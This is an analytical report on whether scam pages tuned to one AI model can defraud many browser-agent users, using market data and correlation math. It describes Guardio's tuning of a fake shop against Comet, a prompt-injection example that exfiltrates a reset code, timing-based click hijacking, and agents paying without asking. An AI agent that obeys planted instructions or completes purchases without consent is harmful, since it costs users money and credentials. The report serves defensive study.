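# Scams tuned to one AI model: whether a single deceptive page can defraud millions of agent users

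## The claim that one page can defraud every user of a model

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types, logs in or pays on a user's behalf. In 2025, Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can take over a tab, became one of the first available to the general public. Google has since added an agent to Chrome, and OpenAI has added several to ChatGPT. Many of the tasks people give these agents end in a purchase, which makes the agents attractive to fraudsters.

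A scam page is a web page built to obtain money, credentials or data by deception, such as a fake shop or a copied bank login. Until recently the readers of these pages were people, who differ in how suspicious they are, what they know and what they are doing when they see the page. When an agent reads the page, the page has to deceive a language model, and the vendor may run the same model for a million other customers. The security firm Guardio has concluded that a fraudster who finds a page that deceives the model can use it on all of them. That conclusion depends on how agents work and what their users have in common.

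### From a request to a payment

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a pair of running shoes for less than $100. The agent works in a loop, which *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes for browser agents in general. Software captures the current state of the page. A language model receives the capture and the user's goal and returns one next step, such as a click on the search box. The software carries out the step on the live page, the page changes, and the loop repeats with a fresh capture until the task is complete, the agent can get no further or the model returns a decision to stop.

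In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, the page has a state *s*, and the agent receives an observation *o* = *O*(*s*) and selects an action *a* based on *o* and the user's goal *g*. The model therefore receives only *o*, and the software around the model determines what *O* keeps from the page.

That software, the scaffold, gives the model its instructions, its view of the page and its tools. The scaffold of *BrowserAgent* (2025), a research system, supplies the user's objective, a simplified version of the current page, the open tabs, the previous actions and any information found so far. The model must respond with an action from a fixed list, such as clicking an element identified by number. Commercial scaffolds are similar. For *AgenticBlabbering*, the security firm Guardio recorded the traffic between Comet and Perplexity's servers and found a short set of commands: navigate, click,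 type, press a key, read the page, take a screenshot and wait.

Scaffolds differ most in the view of a page they supply, so one page can reach the same model as two rather different inputs. Some scaffolds send a screenshot. Others send text, either the page's DOM (the browser's internal tree of everything on the page) or its accessibility tree, a shorter outline that browsers keep for screen readers. According to *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), an agent that works from screenshots may have to scroll before it can select a button lower down, while an agent that works from the page's structure may have that button in its input from the start. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) reports that on sites whose developers never made the interface fully accessible, the accessibility tree can hide important controls or list them in an order that a model has trouble interpreting.

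A page defrauds a user only once money or data has left the user's hands, and the steps before that point vary by product. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI's cloud browser, which runs on a remote machine, stops at login pages and shows a form where the user enters the password. Before the form appears, a separate review model checks where the data is going and whether the page looks like phishing. For payments, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the agent will ask for confirmation, and OpenAI advises users to check the website, recipient and price before they agree. In Chrome, the agent may ask the user to take over and complete a transaction, but Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists purchases without permission among possible errors. In Guardio's 2025 tests, Comet sometimes filled in a saved card and completed the order without asking.

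The strictest arrangement so far is described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November. The user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and approves with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet* explains that the shop receives a substitute payment token, never the card number. A fake shop could still take the sum the user approved, but it would not get a card number to use elsewhere. The user approves only a summary, however, and may not have looked at the page. OpenAI also plans to let users delegate routine purchases under rules on spending limits, product categories and time periods, so some purchases would presumably go through without fresh approval.

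### What a million users have in common

A language model is a very large set of numbers that training has fixed. The vendor keeps copies on its own servers, and each user's agent sends its requests there. TechSpot reported, for instance, that Chrome's auto browse streams the agent's page interactions to Google's servers, where Gemini models process them. A million people share a model when the same numbers produce the next click for all of them, but their sessions are separate. If one copy refuses a page, a copy that processes the same page a minute later has no record of the refusal unless the vendor has built a way to pass it on.

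Copies of the same model can also click on different things. Vendors commonly draw a model's output at random from a range of likely outputs, so two identical requests can end differently. Requests are also seldom identical. OpenAI's always-on assistants, called dots, start with the user's task and what they hold on the user's preferences, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*. One user's agent may therefore reach a shop with a tight budget and a preferred brand that another user's agent doesn't have. Even the model may vary within a single product. Dots started out on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but by December OpenAI was describing a "family of models" behind them, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026).

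A model monoculture exists when many users' agents run on the same model, or on models with the same weaknesses. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a single variety planted over a wide area. Models from different vendors can share weaknesses if they have a common ancestry. For example, distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may pass on weaknesses along with skills.

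### Three ways a page can mislead an agent

The oldest kind is ordinary fraud written for people. Fake shops copy a brand's logo, marketing language and product images, and by 15 November 2026 the data company Spokeo had identified 65 of them imitating 60 brands, according to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*. These shops can deceive agents and AI search tools without being designed to, because the tools look for goods in the same places as people do. When asked where to buy clothes by the streetwear brand Stussy, Perplexity recommended a copycat store as the official one. *ScamWorld* (2026), a test environment for web agents, sorts such schemes into fourteen families, including investment fraud, goods that never arrive, subscription fraud, credential phishing and malicious downloads. An agent counts as deceived when it takes the harmful final action, and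 the deception rate is the share of visits to scam pages in which it does so. In all of these cases the agent is doing what its user asked but is mistaken about who it is dealing with.

Manipulative interface design, such as pre-ticked boxes and hard-to-find cancel buttons, can work without any false statement. Agents have an additional weakness, which Jiang and colleagues traced to the delay between capturing a page and clicking on it. The page can keep changing while the model produces its next step, which often takes several seconds. On the *Forbes* homepage, an advertisement can load late over the spot the agent is about to click, so the agent clicks the advertisement instead. No one there intends to trick an agent, but someone who controls a page could time such changes on purpose, or change a price after the agent has compared it with the user's limit. The attacker would not touch the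 agent, the model or its instructions, and the page would still work normally for human visitors. Because the fault is in the scaffold, the model may have judged everything it saw correctly, and two products with different models could share the fault.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, to make the agent act against its user. In an example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, a user asks for a restaurant for a group dinner, and during the search the agent encounters a malicious comment telling it to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to another site. The attack is possible because a model receives its user's request and the page's text together and cannot reliably separate commands from content. The Hacker News reported that OpenAI said in December 2025 that such weaknesses were "unlikely to ever"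 be fully resolved in agentic browsers. Researchers usually measure injections by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

The categories overlap slightly. In one of its tests, Guardio planted text that only the agent would read, which makes it an injection, but the text worked by persuasion, presenting a harmful click as a helpful one. Still, the evidence for each category needs to be kept separate. A high success rate for planted instructions doesn't measure how often an agent will pay a fake shop, and a model trained to ignore planted commands may still trust a well-made fake storefront.

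### Guardio's claim and its wording

Guardio made the argument first in August 2025, in *Scamlexity*, a report by its researchers Nati Tal and Shaked Chen. Tal and Chen wrote that scammers no longer had to trick millions of different people, since "they only need to break one AI model", and that breaking one "could mean compromising millions of users simultaneously". They also predicted that scammers, who have access to the same models as their victims, would privately test scams on those models until one worked.

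In March 2026 Chen demonstrated that rehearsal in the report *AgenticBlabbering*. He and his colleagues used Comet's objections to revise a scam page until the agent went through with the fraud. A scam page revised in this way until a particular model accepts it is called a tuned page. Because the revisions made the page more convincing, it counts as ordinary fraud rather than injection. Chen concluded that once attackers have a version that works, "it works on everyone who relies on that same agent", which is the best-known form of the claim. He wrote that older scams had to contend with each person's own psychology and defences.

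The first formulation is about a model and the second is about an agent, meaning a model inside one particular scaffold with one vendor's safeguards. A page that exploits the model exposes customers of every product built on it, including products the scammer never tried. If the page instead exploits the combination of model, scaffold and safeguards, it affects only one product and may stop working at that product's next update. The claim also became stronger. In 2025 a broken model "could" expose millions, and by 2026 Guardio expected scams to work "flawlessly on first contact". Yet Tal and Chen had themselves noted that repeated runs of their fake-shop test gave different results, with Comet sometimes refusing and sometimes handing the checkout back to the user.

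Guardio also has a commercial interest in the claim. It makes a browser extension that catches scams in real time, as Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* noted. *Guardio turns extension into AI safety API*, from the investor-research site Sacra, describes a second business supplying scam checks to the makers of AI browsers and agents. Both kinds of customer have more reason to buy if the claim is right. This does not make the claim false, and a firm that tracks live scams is well placed to notice a new one, but the claim needs support from people with no stake in it.

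### Six premises

The claim combines six premises, each of which could be false on its own. Four of them must all be true for a single page to defraud many of a model's users. The other two concern the comparison with older scams and the remedy people usually propose.

The claim first requires that many users share a model. Market data can help test this if they count the users of agents that can act, broken down by model. The number of people who chat with an AI system is a poor guide to how many let one shop and pay for them, and a product's name does not always identify the model underneath.

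To work on everyone, the page must also get the same response each time. It may not, because a model's output is partly random and users' requests and scaffolds differ. Controlled experiments can test this by showing one page to one model many times and measuring the repeat rate, which is how often a page or attack that worked once on a model works on it again. Probability models can then use the repeat rate to estimate the expected number of victims, and can separate the effect of users sharing a model from the effect of that model being easy to fool.

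Tuning must cost less than the scam brings in. Economic models of the scammer's return address this, and demonstrations such as Guardio's show how many attempts tuning takes and how long. Vendors' usage limits give a rough idea of how much a scammer can test on one account. At the launch of auto browse, Google allowed subscribers 20 or 200 tasks a day, depending on their plan, and OpenAI's agent mode, since discontinued, allowed 40 or 400 messages a month on its individual plans. A scammer can open more accounts, so these limits raise the cost of tuning but don't prevent it. The cost also depends on whether the vendor changes its model or safeguards, because a change may force the scammer to start over. Guardio likens its method to a generative adversarial network, in which two AI systems improve by competing with each other, but in its demonstration only the page improved.

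Even a perfectly tuned page earns nothing until agents visit it. It has to attract them through advertisements, search results or emails before a blocklist, a hosting company or the agent's vendor cuts it off. Laboratory experiments don't test this, because the experimenter delivers the page to the agent. The relevant evidence is reported cases on deployed products and records of how long scam pages stay online. Computer worms, which spread through uniform software, offer a historical comparison for how quickly an attack spreads relative to how quickly the flaw is fixed.

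The contrast with older scams is easy to overstate, and it assumes that humans vary more than copies of a model do. A single old phishing page could also reach a great many people, and it could make money while fooling only a small fraction of them. The size of that fraction might have changed, or the way failures cluster, with nearly every visitor falling for one page and nearly none for the next. This clustering is called correlated failure, in which many systems fail on the same input because they share a cause. Testing the assumption requires experiments that show people and models the same pages, and that run each model repeatedly to compare its variation with the variation among people.

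Finally, users spread over several models might lose less to any one page. This depends on transfer, which is whether an attack made for one model also works on another. If pages transfer easily, a choice of vendors protects users very little. Direct evidence comes from experiments that try the same page on several models and from tests of mixed systems in which a second model checks the first. Evidence about repair is also relevant, because a vendor whose customers all run one model can correct it for all of them at once.

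## Market data: how many agent users share a model

Most people who use an AI assistant use one of a few products. ChatGPT has between 45% and 81% of the market, depending on the measure, but those figures mostly describe people who chat. Far fewer people let an assistant choose a shop and pay, and estimates of how many come from surveys of what people say they would do.

### Shares of the assistant market

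Four estimates from 2026 use four different measures. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) compares visits to the websites of seven assistants, using data from the analytics firm Similarweb. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate by the firm Graphite, which added mobile app sessions to Similarweb data. Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* gives the research firm Sensor Tower's figures for monthly users in 25 countries and regions. Kantrowitz's *New Data* (2026) gives figures from the app-data firm Apptopia on Americans who use the mobile apps daily.

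| Estimate | What it counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes, September 2026 | web and app sessions, six assistants | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% |
| Momentic, October 2026 | web visits, seven assistants | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Business Standard, May 2026 | monthly users | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Kantrowitz, January 2026 | daily US mobile app users | 45.3% | 25.1% | not given |

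Web visits leave out most of what people do with ChatGPT. It had about 6 billion web visits in October, while Graphite estimated 61 billion web and app sessions in September. Sensor Tower's figure of 46% is lower partly because it seems to count people once for each assistant they use. Dividing each assistant's user count by its share always gives a total of about 2.4 billion, which suggests that the total is the sum of every assistant's users. Kantrowitz reported that 20% of chatbot users had at least two apps by the end of 2025. The proportion of assistant users who use ChatGPT at all is therefore higher than 46%.

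The number of users determines how many people a scammer could target, and the number of sessions affects how often each user's agent could encounter the page. But all four estimates cover assistants in general, and a count of visits to Gemini's website may not include Chrome's auto browse.

Guardio's best-known tests used Comet, a browser made by Perplexity, which had 0.8% of web visits in October after a 60% fall in a year. Visits to Perplexity's website are only a loose guide to how many people use Comet, but a page that works only on Comet would still reach far fewer people than one that works on ChatGPT.

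Some agents run on a large company's model under another company's name. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate by Tully and colleagues that three companies supplied 88% of the market for models that businesses access through an API, which lets their own software call a model. A shopper who avoids the big assistants may therefore still be using one of the models behind them.

### Siri and Gemini

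It can be hard to tell from outside whether two products share a model. In January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple announced that Apple's next generation of models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" and would help power a new Siri. In April, MacTech's *Google confirms that Gemini will power the upcoming, more personalized version* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Apple had permission to distil Gemini and full access to the model, so Apple's smaller models could learn to imitate Gemini's internal computations as well as its answers.

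Apple's executives gave a narrower account in June, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said Apple used none of the models Google deploys to its customers. Amar Subramanya, its vice president for AI, said Apple had trained four of its five new models on proprietary data and refined them using outputs from Gemini's most advanced models. The fifth, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, matters most for scams because it handles agentic tool use. Subramanya said its quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models", which leaves open how much of the model comes from Gemini. Apple says in its technical description that it built the whole family "in collaboration with Google".

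By Apple's account, Siri and Chrome's agent run on different models, so Siri's users should not be counted among Gemini's. The two models may still share weaknesses through distillation, but only testing the same pages on both products could show whether they do.

### Shoppers who let an agent pay

Commerce's *Two-Thirds of Consumers Are Ready to Try Agentic Shopping* (2026) reports a survey of 3,000 online shoppers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, which the research firm Logica conducted for Commerce and PayPal. Among the Americans, 28% already used AI tools when shopping, and 67% were interested in tools that could research products and buy them. Across all three countries, people mainly wanted help with research and comparison rather than checkout. Commerce and PayPal both sell services to online shops, so they gain if interest looks high.

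PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* reports that more than half of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 6% would let one buy on its own. IT-Online's *Consumers want AI to help with shopping, not make purchase decisions* (2026) describes a January 2026 Gartner survey of 322 US consumers. Willingness to let AI make the purchase decision peaked at 11%, for cheap categories such as personal care and household supplies. Because the sample was small, the true figure could easily be three points higher or lower.

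In contrast, a survey by the media agency Croud found that 69% of more than 2,000 Americans would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction. ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* notes that Croud commissioned the research and did not publish detailed field dates or a margin of error. Much of the difference may come from what the surveys asked. Someone who would let an assistant reorder the same detergent every month could say yes to Croud and still refuse to let AI decide what to buy. That person has little to fear from a fake shop, because the product and the seller stay the same. The 6% and 11% figures are closer to the share of people who are most exposed, those who let an agent choose the seller and pay without checking.

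Even those figures probably overstate current behaviour, since people who say they would delegate a purchase may never have done so. Counts of actual use tend to be too broad. Amazon says more than 250 million customers used its shopping assistant during 2026, but that includes everyone who asked it a question. The assistant can buy an item automatically when the price falls to a level the customer has set, with 24 hours to cancel. Only its "Buy for Me" feature takes it to other merchants. Merchants can't supply the number of people who delegate purchases either, since none of those in PYMNTS's study could fully connect visits from AI tools to completed purchases.

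People who approve each purchase are a larger group, and a scam can still reach some of them. Shopping surveys also leave out phishing, which requires only that a user let an agent log in somewhere.

### One product, several models

A product's user count overstates how many people share a model if the product runs on more than one. Versions change quickly. According to Momentic, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, so a Claude user could be on any of three models released within about two weeks, or on an older one still in service. Companies often reserve their most capable models for paying customers, and some models reach only selected groups. Google at first limited its newest models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, to cybersecurity defenders and partners. Companies also commonly release an update to some users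 before others, so two versions run side by side for a time.

Some products choose a model separately for each request. On Apple's devices, software called the System Orchestrator sends a query to a model on the device or in the cloud, depending on how complex the request is and how much personal context it needs. The choice also depends on the device, because only Apple's most capable chips can run the larger on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced. Apple says this model has 20 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, but uses only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. A small component selects which ones to load for each prompt. Different parts of the model could therefore process requests from two people with the same phone.

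Tuning is harder because a scammer who tests a page with a simple request may be testing one model, while a victim with a more complicated request or an older phone gets another. The same problem could arise with OpenAI's dots, which also run on a family of models. Differences between scaffolds make it worse.

How much protection this gives depends on how different the models are. Apple's models all "shared a common initial foundation" before the company specialised them, and successive versions of a commercial model may share much of their training data. A deceptive page that exploits something the models inherited may work on all of them.

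### Shared search, browsers and blocklists

Agents with unrelated models can still depend on the same software and data. The search index, a search engine's stored catalogue of pages, often determines which shops an agent sees before its model can judge them. If two assistants use the same index and a fake shop ranks highly in it, both may recommend the shop. Related models can also draw on different data, as with Siri. Federighi said that Apple does not use Google Search as its knowledge base, and answers about current events come from Apple's own World Knowledge Service. A fake shop that ranks well on Google might therefore never reach a Siri user, even if Siri's models have inherited some of Gemini's weaknesses.

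Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and Comet are all built on Chromium, Google's open-source browser project. A security flaw in Chromium could expose users of all three, whichever AI model their agents use.

Browsers also share blocklists of known malicious sites, which they use to warn people away. Chrome, Firefox and Safari have all used Google's Safe Browsing list. Every browser that relies on the list lets a new scam page through until the page is added, but that one entry then protects all their users.

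### Reliance on a few models

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research by more than 100 experts, says that widespread reliance on a small number of models creates single points of failure. According to the report, a few models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, with effects on billions of users, and a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. The report adds that "ostensibly independent models may share vulnerabilities", because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways, which is known as model convergence.

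The research cited on how faults spread mostly concerns decisions about people, such as who gets a job. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, is a mathematical model of employers who rank applicants with the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems with common components fail the same individuals. Sharing training data made failures overlap more. Sharing a foundation model, a general model adapted for particular uses, had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. If that carries over to agents, two products built on one model could respond differently to the same scam page.

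In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue that models represent data more similarly as they grow larger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives two reasons to expect models to share weaknesses. Foundation models learn from largely overlapping data, and some learn from data that other models generated. Neither work tested scam pages on agents, and two models can represent a page similarly without both being deceived by it. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also found no established methods for modelling what happens when a single point of failure in AI fails.

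### From market share to exposure

Guardio's figure of "millions" is a plausible count of the people who might share a model. ChatGPT had 1.11 billion monthly users in May, so if only 1% of them let an agent buy things, that would be 11 million people. The 1% is illustrative, since survey results from American consumers do not transfer easily to a product with 330 million users in India. A single ChatGPT model may also serve only some of those 11 million.

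A user is exposed only if their agent can reach the scam page. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), and retailers disagree about how much access to allow. Target sells its products inside ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, so customers can buy there without sending an agent to an unfamiliar site. These buyers would add to the number of people who shop through AI, but not much to the number a fake shop could defraud.

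A fake shop depends on customers willing to buy from an unfamiliar seller. According to PYMNTS, 45% of consumers who shop with AI have bought from a retailer they had never tried, although more than half of those who use AI for research they once did on Amazon still buy there. A better measure of exposure would be the number of purchases, broken down by model version, in which an agent paid a shop its user had never used before. OpenAI and Google could probably calculate this from their own records.

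## Probability models: how a shared model changes the number of victims

Market data can help estimate how many agents might reach a scam page. The number defrauded would depend on how often an agent falls for the page and how closely one agent's response predicts another's.

Suppose a page receives *N* visits. Each visitor falls for it with probability *p*, averaged over all the pages a scammer might put up. The correlation between any two visitors to the same page is *ρ* (rho). If *ρ* is 0, the fact that one visitor fell for a page gives no information about the next. If *ρ* is 1, it settles what the next will do. The average number of victims is *Np*, and the variance, which measures how widely the number spreads around that average, is

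*N p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*N* − 1) *ρ*]

The formula is easier to follow in the expanded form that *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* (Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, 2006) applies to loan defaults. Each of the *N* visitors adds *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome. Each visitor is also paired with each of the other *N* − 1, and each pairing adds *ρp*(1 − *p*), because correlated visitors tend to be fooled together or resist together. The number of pairings grows with the square of *N*, so when *N* is large, even a small correlation can account for most of the variance.

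*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a preprint from the company Bud Ecosystem, gives *ρ* a more concrete meaning. It studies repeated attempts at security tasks, but the same mathematics applies to repeated visits to a page. Each page has its own success rate, and *ρ* is the variance of those rates divided by *p*(1 − *p*). This ratio is 0 if every page works equally well and 1 if each page deceives either all its visitors or none.

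### Ten thousand visits

With 10,000 visits and a *p* of 5%, independent human visitors produce 500 victims on average. The variance is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 475, so the standard deviation (its square root) is about 22. The total will usually lie between about 457 and 543.

Now suppose the visitors are agents that run on the same model, receive the same input and have no randomness in their output. One page in twenty deceives all 10,000, and the other nineteen deceive nobody. The average is still 500 victims per page (5% of 10,000), but the standard deviation is about 2,180, a hundred times what it would be if each visitor were deceived independently.

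Sharing a model therefore doesn't raise the average number of victims. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a paper on false alerts, states the general rule that the expected total is "unchanged by correlation". A scammer who puts up one untested page can expect to take the same total from people as from identical agents, but 95% of the time the scammer will get nothing from the agents.

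Real people do not fall for scams fully independently, because some scam pages are more convincing than others. If half of a scammer's pages deceive 2% of people and the other half deceive 8%, the average is still 5%, but *ρ* is about 0.02 and the standard deviation rises to about 300. Older scams therefore already had some correlated failure, and scams on agents differ in degree.

### Testing before release

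The expected number of victims rises if the scammer can test pages before choosing which to release. Suppose the scammer makes 100 independent pages, each with a 5% chance of working, and tests each one once on a private copy of the agent. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the chance that at least one works is 99.4%. If the scammer releases only a page that worked, and the agents are identical and deterministic, all 10,000 visitors fall for it. The expected number of victims is therefore about 9,940, roughly twenty times the 500 expected without testing.

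A scammer gains much less by testing pages on people. If every page deceives 5% of people, testing leaves the expected number of victims at 500. If pages differ as in the 2% and 8% example, a scammer who finds an 8% page can expect 800 victims. Finding one also takes longer, because the scammer might have to show each page to a hundred people to tell a 2% page from an 8% page, while one visit by a deterministic agent is enough to tell whether a page deceives it.

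The 99.4% figure assumes that the 100 pages succeed or fail independently. But pages by one scammer probably resemble each other, and the model may be immune to everything that scammer knows how to make. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows that, for a given average success rate, this kind of variation can only lower the chance that at least one page works. For example, if the model is equally likely to resist all of the scammer's pages or to fall for one in ten, the average success rate is still 5%, but the chance that at least one page works drops to about 50%.

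Each new version of Guardio's page had a better chance of working than a random new page would have had, because it was tuned on the results of earlier versions. The formula for repeated tries assumes they are independent, so a scammer who tunes a page may need far fewer than 100 tries.

### A repeat rate of 50%

Commercial agents are not deterministic, so suppose that a page which worked once works again only half the time, a repeat rate of 50%. The repeat rate is tied to the correlation by a short formula:

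repeat rate = *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 5% and the repeat rate is 50%, *ρ* is about 0.47. An untested page still gets 500 victims on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,500. The scammer who tests 100 pages still has a 99.4% chance of finding one that works, but only half the visitors now fall for it, so the expected number of victims is about 4,970.

| Visitors | *ρ* | Average victims, untested page | Standard deviation | Average victims after testing |
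|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, all pages equally good | 0 | 500 | 22 | 500 |
| People, half the pages at 2% and half at 8% | 0.02 | 500 | 301 | up to 800 |
| Agents, 50% repeat rate | 0.47 | 500 | 1,500 | 4,970 |
| Agents, identical and deterministic | 1 | 500 | 2,180 | 9,940 |

The last row represents Guardio's claim that a working page "works on everyone." Even if such a page worked only half the time, testing would still multiply the number of victims by ten. Testing multiplies the number by roughly the repeat rate divided by *p*, so it matters most for a model that resists nearly all untested pages. If a model falls for 80% of ordinary scam pages, 10,000 visits already produce 8,000 victims on average, and testing can add at most 2,000. In that case the main problem is that the model is easy to deceive, and it would be nearly as bad if every user had a different model that was equally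 easy to deceive.

The same repeat rate can also come from very different mixes of pages. Perhaps one page in ten works on half of all visits and the rest never work. Once a page has worked once, further testing is then pointless, because no page does better than 50%. Or success rates might vary smoothly, with a few pages that nearly always work and many that work only occasionally. Under a beta distribution, a standard model for such variation, with the same *p* and *ρ*, a page that passes five tests in a row will work on the next visit about 83% of the time, but only about one page in a hundred passes all five. A scammer willing to make several hundred pages could then expect more than 8,000 victims. Whether that is worth the money depends on what pages and tests cost.

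Evidence on the correlation between copies of a model also comes from a different task. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave copies of four small open models two-choice questions about common misconceptions. Errors by copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for different models. On many questions, nearly all the copies were right or nearly all were wrong. Making the output more random reduced the correlation but did not eliminate it. For one model, raising the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54.

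In the example of 10,000 visits, a correlation of 0.68 would give a standard deviation of about 1,800 victims, and 0.40 would give about 1,370. Even if users were spread over several models, their outcomes would still be considerably correlated. These figures are illustrations, because nobody in the experiment was trying to defraud the models. Begin and colleagues also acknowledge that the correlation could be inflated because the questions target misconceptions the models may all have learned from similar text.

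### Monoculture without an attacker

So far the calculation has assumed that users share a model. Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model lets each party decide for itself whether to use the shared system. They found that everyone can end up worse off, even without an attack or an unexpected event.

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value that the firms can't observe. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a ranking from an algorithm. Both make mistakes, but the algorithm makes fewer. The two human evaluators make their mistakes independently, while firms that use the algorithm get the same list. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate still available on its list.

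If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second always gets the algorithm's second choice. With separate evaluators, it gets its own evaluator's first choice whenever the other firm has hired someone else. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two conditions:

- When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list.
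- The firm that hires second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, since the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other firm does. Yet the two firms together would hire better people if both kept their human evaluators.

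The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. In one example with three candidates, the firms' combined welfare was about 4% lower with the algorithm, and in a three-firm example each firm's expected benefit fell only from about 0.552 to 0.551. Under one common model of ranking, sharing has no effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) generalises the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. It proves that when firms choose for themselves, total welfare is at least half of the best achievable, provided no candidate has negative value and each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

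The hiring model helps explain how a monoculture of browser agents could form and persist. Each user may have a good reason to pick the most accurate agent, and no single user can fix the problem by switching to another. But the model does not show that sharing an agent makes scams worse. Its firms lose because they compete for the same candidates, so one firm's choice changes who is left for the other. Shoppers' agents don't compete in this way, since one user's loss to a fake shop doesn't leave a worse shop for the next user. When users don't compete and there is no attacker, sharing an agent doesn't change the average number of victims.

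One user's choice of agent can harm other users if it makes the underlying model more profitable to attack. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) includes this effect in a model of many agents built on one foundation model. If the attacker's prize grows with the number of agents but the cost of the attack does not, the agents' shared risk also grows with their number. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve, but the paper gives only their own views, is preliminary and uses illustrative numbers. It supports the direction of Guardio's argument, but not any particular number of victims.

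### Why insurers fear correlated losses

Two groups of customers can have the same expected losses and still cost an insurer very different amounts to cover. Suppose an insurer covers the 10,000 visits in the example, and each victim loses $100. Expected claims are $50,000 whether the visitors are independent or identical agents. If they are independent, the standard deviation is about $2,200, and a reserve of $57,000 will almost always be enough. If they are identical, there is a 5% chance that the insurer has to pay $1 million. It must hold that much or buy cover from another insurer, and it will pass the cost on to its customers.

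Selling more policies reduces an insurer's risk relative to expected claims only when losses are independent. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 independent visits cuts the standard deviation from 4.4% of expected claims to 1.4%. With identical agents it stays at 436%. Nagaraj and Lee reach the same result for a fleet of agents that share a model, where adding agents cannot bring the average loss in the worst cases below a certain level.

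Insurers faced this problem with computer worms before AI agents existed. Bohme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, separated correlation inside one company from correlation across companies. An insider attack may damage many of a firm's systems without affecting any other firm, whereas a worm can hit thousands of firms at once. Correlation inside a company affects whether that company wants insurance, and correlation across companies affects the premium an insurer sets. A tuned page would be closer to the worm, because its victims would only need to have the agent in common.

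Insurers now raise the same concern about AI. Chubb's *AI Risk Manager Guide* warns that AI losses "may become more correlated and systemic", partly because companies rely more on outside vendors. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. His comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, because 10,000 claims could also add up to far more than $400 million.

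According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked regulators to let them exclude certain AI claims from coverage. In 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026). These exclusions apply to claims against businesses, so they don't affect a shopper's own loss to a fake shop, but they could matter if defrauded users sued an agent's vendor. They are also weak evidence that correlated losses are already occurring. For example, one lawsuit that insurers cite is a solar company's claim against Google for at least $110 million over an AI-generated summary, which is a single large dispute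 rather than thousands of linked ones.

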